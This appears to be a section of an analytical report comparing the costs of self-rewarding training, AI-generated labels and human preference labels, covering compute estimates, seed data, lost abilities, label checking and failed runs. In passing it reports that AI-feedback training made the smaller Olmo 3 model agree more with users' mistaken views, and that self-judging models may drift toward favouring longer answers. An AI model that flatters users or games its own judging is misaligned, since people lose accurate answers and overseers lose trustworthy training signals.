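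Yuan and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter self-rewarding model on 10,906 preference pairs over two rounds. Each pair required at least four answers, and each answer was graded three times, so the experiment needed at least 43,624 answers and 130,872 gradings. The true numbers were higher because prompts with tied scores also used answers and gradings but gave no pair.

For 100,000 pairs, the minimum is 400,000 answers and 1.2 million gradings. To turn these into tokens, assume:

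- A prompt has 50 tokens and an answer 350. In tests, the models that wrote the training answers averaged 1,092 and 1,552 characters, and a token is about four characters.
- For each grading, the model reads 750 tokens, made up of the prompt, the answer and about 350 tokens of instructions.
- Each grading takes 150 tokens to write, since the instructions allow a justification of up to 100 words.

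| Step | Times | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | 400,000 | 20 million | 140 million |
| Grading them | 1,200,000 | 900 million | 180 million |
| Total | | 920 million | 320 million |

A model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion arithmetic operations per token. Suppose Nvidia's H100 chip performs 400 trillion operations a second when the model is reading, which is about 40% of its rated speed. Suppose also that it runs at a tenth of that when the model is writing, because the model produces each answer one token at a time. One chip can then read about 2,860 tokens a second and write 286. The job takes 89 hours of reading and 311 of writing, or 400 hours.

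EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour for actual transactions in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. The 400 hours cost about $1,100 at the lower price and $1,400 at the higher. The original experiment was about a ninth of this size, so repeating its answers and gradings would cost about $120. Chip prices have risen since October, but not by enough to matter here. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's newer B200 at the end of November. Even at that price, and if the B200 were no faster, 400 hours would cost $3,800.

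Every method requires some of the same computing. People and stronger models also need two answers per pair to compare. Generating these answers on the same chips would cost about $190. Training on the finished pairs with DPO takes about four times as many operations per token as reading them and adds about $85.

The $1,100 is very little compared with the cost of human labels, but it is not obviously cheap compared with labels from another model. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, the self-rewarding job would cost $252 and the simple comparisons $23. Self-rewarding uses more tokens because it generates four answers and twelve gradings for each pair, while Lee and colleagues' labeller judges each pair twice. A developer that can use a cheap, competent judge doesn't save money by having the model judge itself. Self-improvement makes more sense when no stronger judge exists, or when the stronger judge's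 owner forbids training on its output.

The cost also depends on how well the model judges. Without the examples of grading, Yuan and colleagues got 541 usable pairs instead of 3,964 from a similar number of prompts. At that rate, each pair costs more than seven times as much, and the whole job costs about $8,000.

### The seed data

Yuan and colleagues took their 3,200 human answers, and the rankings behind their 1,630 example judgments, from a public collection, so Meta paid nothing for them. If a developer had to commission them, and a writer earning $30 an hour took twenty minutes per answer, the vendor would charge about $15 per answer, or $48,000 for all 3,200. At $3.75 each, 1,630 rankings would add about $6,100. The team started with more than 1,630 rankings, because it discarded every judgment that contradicted the human order.

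With this seed data, self-rewarding costs about $55,000, nearly all of it for human labor. Labels from human raters paid the same wages cost $375,000, so self-rewarding still saves about 85%. If each item cost $100 instead, the seed data would cost $483,000 and the labels $10 million.

The comparison is a little unfair to self-rewarding, since human and AI labelling also usually start from a fine-tuned model, which needs examples written by people. If the developer needs the 3,200 answers anyway, the only extra human cost is the $6,100 for rankings. The developer also buys the seed data only once, but may need new human labels each time the policy has changed substantially. A second set of 100,000 human labels would cost another $375,000, while a second set of self-generated labels would cost about $1,100.

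### When computing costs more than the labels

Answers of 350 tokens suit a chat assistant. A model that reasons at length may write 10,000 tokens, and its judge has to read them all. Some methods also use many more attempts per question, such as the 64 in TTRL, the experiments with majority voting. The following table assumes that grading a long answer takes 10,400 tokens of reading and 1,000 of writing, and it ignores the extra work that very long texts require:

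| Computing for 100,000 pairs | On rented H100s | At $8 and $40 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 answers of 350 tokens | $1,100 | $20,200 |
| 4 answers of 10,000 tokens | $17,200 | $308,000 |
| 64 answers of 10,000 tokens | $275,000 | $4.9 million |

The right-hand column uses the prices of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as a rough guide to the cost of running a much larger model. A developer running its own model presumably pays less than it charges customers.

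If human labels cost $0.67 each, computing costs more than it saves when a large model writes long answers, or when a 70-billion-parameter model writes 64 of them. At $3.75 a label, this happens only when the large model writes 64 long answers. At $100 a label, computing costs less than the labels in all of these settings. Writing on the rented chips costs about $2.66 per million tokens, so $0.67 pays for about 250,000 tokens per pair and $100 pays for about 37 million. The original self-rewarding settings use 3,200 tokens per pair.

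These thresholds suggest that self-improvement saves the most money where human judgment is most expensive, in fields such as law, medicine and advanced programming. But a model's judgment of its own work is also hardest to trust in these fields, unless a program can check the answers.

### InstructGPT's computing

OpenAI published the amount of computing it used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The unit is the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. On the assumptions above, that is 60 hours on an H100, or $164:

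| Training of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining | Cost on H100s at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% | $598,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% | $800 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% | $9,900 |

The figure for reinforcement learning is probably an underestimate, because the policy generates text during that stage, which uses the chips less efficiently. Even so, the labels must have been the larger cost. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. At $3.75 a ranking, a low rate for reading up to nine answers, that comes to about $124,000.

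OpenAI concluded that aligning a model was cheap compared with pretraining it, and that spending on alignment helped with its customers' tasks more than spending on a larger model. That was right for 2022, but the 1.6% figure is a poor guide to current practice. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1 cost about $500,000 in computing, about fifty times the estimate for InstructGPT, and the leading developers have greatly expanded this stage since then.

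### Abilities lost in training

The term "alignment tax" became common partly through InstructGPT. After reinforcement learning, the model did worse than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension (SQuADv2 and DROP), common sense (HellaSwag) and translation from French. OpenAI then mixed in pretraining updates, which reduced the declines on every test and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though the model still did worse on reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI also tried a stronger KL penalty, but it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

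The remedy reduced quality only slightly, since labellers liked the resulting models about as much. As a side effect, the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size when trained this way, while the other InstructGPT models were more truthful.

Yuan and colleagues report that their self-rewarding models mostly kept their abilities. Their results on five tests are more mixed:

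| Test | Pretrained Llama 2 | After the human answers | After answers and judgments | After two rounds of self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (harder science questions) | 57.4 | 56.0 | 57.5 | 53.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 56.8 | 50.7 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 68.9 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 69.4 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 25.3 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 31.9 |

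Self-training lowered four of the five scores, but whether the model got worse overall depends on the starting point. Compared with the pretrained model, the final model scored about four points lower on ARC and two lower on HellaSwag, but nearly seven higher on factual questions. Fine-tuning on the human examples alone lowered the mathematics score by six points. Adding examples of grading more than reversed that loss, but the experiment doesn't explain why.

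Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show losses in both accuracy and variety. Ordinary self-rewarding lowered the mathematics score of Zhang and colleagues' larger model by about one point. The loss of variety can be much larger. Over 15 rounds of R-Zero, the share of problems that Wang and colleagues' model solved at least once in eight attempts fell by about 20 points. An average score can hide part of this loss, because a model can give one good answer more reliably while losing the alternatives. Many users would accept that trade, but it is a bad one for a developer who plans to train the model further, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives.

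AI feedback can also change a model's behaviour. In the best recent example, training on other models' answers and judgments more than doubled the rate at which the smaller Olmo 3 model agreed with users' mistaken views. But preference training does not always reduce ability. DeepSeek-R1's mathematics score rose slightly in the last stage of its training, which combined AI labels with automatic checks. Keeping checkable problems in the training mixture may have protected its mathematical ability, much as including pretraining text protected InstructGPT's reading ability.

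Evidence on human preference labels is older, and InstructGPT is probably still the clearest case. It would be rash to rank the three sources by alignment tax, because the experiments used different models, tests and amounts of training. None of them varied only the source of the labels and then measured the abilities lost.

### Checking the labels

A developer who replaces human labels with AI labels still needs some human labels to check that the replacement works. Their cost depends on the precision required and hardly at all on the number of AI labels. If a judge agrees with people about 78% of the time, a random sample of 3,500 pairs measures the agreement rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, and a sample of 400 to within about 4. Lee and colleagues' best prompt for summaries beat the simplest one by 1.9 points, a difference that 400 labels would probably not have detected.

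| Human labels | At $0.67 | At $3.75 | At $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, to find large faults | $270 | $1,500 | $40,000 |
| 3,500, to compare prompts | $2,300 | $13,100 | $350,000 |
| 6,000, to correct selected AI labels | $4,000 | $22,500 | $600,000 |

The last row follows Xu and colleagues' method, in which people relabel the 6% of pairs the judge is most likely to have mislabeled. In all but the cheapest cases, checking the AI labels by hand costs far more than producing them. At $100 a label, a human-labeled sample of 3,500 costs nearly forty times as much as 100,000 labels from a top reasoning model. Cheaper tokens will save little more, because human labeling already accounts for most of the cost.

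Self-rewarding needs the same check, but the judge changes in every round. Yuan and colleagues held out 541 ranked examples from the training data and tested each version of the model on them. A fixed sample can be reused at no extra cost, but it contains old answers, so it may miss a fault that affects only the latest ones, such as a growing preference for longer answers. Finding such a fault requires new human labels.

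All three methods also require a test of the finished model. Lee and colleagues used about 6,000 human ratings for theirs, which would cost $22,500 at $3.75 each, again more than the AI labels.

### Failed runs

Published prices nearly always cover only the run that worked. If a fraction $q$ of runs succeed and every failed run continues to the end, the expected cost of getting one success is $1/q$ times the cost of a single run. In one of Lin's experiments, one of three chains of training runs fell to a success rate of zero. With $q = 2/3$, the expected cost is one and a half times the price of a single run. This adds only $550 to the $1,100 job, but it raises the cost of the $4.9 million job to $7.4 million. If the developer could recognize a failing run halfway through, the expected cost of the larger job would fall to $6.2 million. A monitoring method that saves this $1.2 million is worth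 paying for, even if it needs some human labels or an answer key.

What a failure wastes depends on the method. If a training run on human labels fails, the developer can usually repeat it with the same labels and pay only for computing. Failure is more expensive when raters worked from bad instructions, because the developer has to buy new labels. If it throws away one in six of the labels it buys, the price rises from $375,000 to $450,000, or from $10 million to $12 million. AI labels are so cheap that the developer can rewrite the prompt and label everything again. In self-improvement, the answers and gradings from a deteriorating model are useless for further training, so the developer has to return to an earlier version and generate new ones.

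None of these totals includes staff time. If an engineer costs a company $200 an hour, a 40-hour week spent investigating a collapsed run costs $8,000, seven times the computing cost of the basic self-rewarding job.

### The methods side by side

| For 100,000 pairs | Human labels | Labels from a stronger model | Self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | $67,000 at the 2023 rate, $375,000 at $3.75 each, $10 million at $100 each | $11 to $9,300 | None after the seed data, which cost $54,000 to $483,000 if commissioned |
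| Computing, with DPO | About $300 | About $300 | About $1,200 with short answers; up to $4.9 million with 64 long ones from a large model |
| Outside dependence | Vendors and raters, again whenever the labels go stale | Access to the stronger model and permission to train on its output | Seed data, prompts, and another model or people to decide when to stop |
| Lost ability | Reading comprehension and translation in InstructGPT, partly restored by pretraining updates | More agreement with users' mistakes in Olmo 3; no loss in mathematics in DeepSeek-R1's last stage | Four points on ARC for Yuan and colleagues; a large loss of variety in long runs of R-Zero |
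| Checking | Inspection of the early batches, part of which the buyer expects to discard | $2,300 to $350,000 for 3,500 human labels | The same, with fresh labels as the model's answers change |
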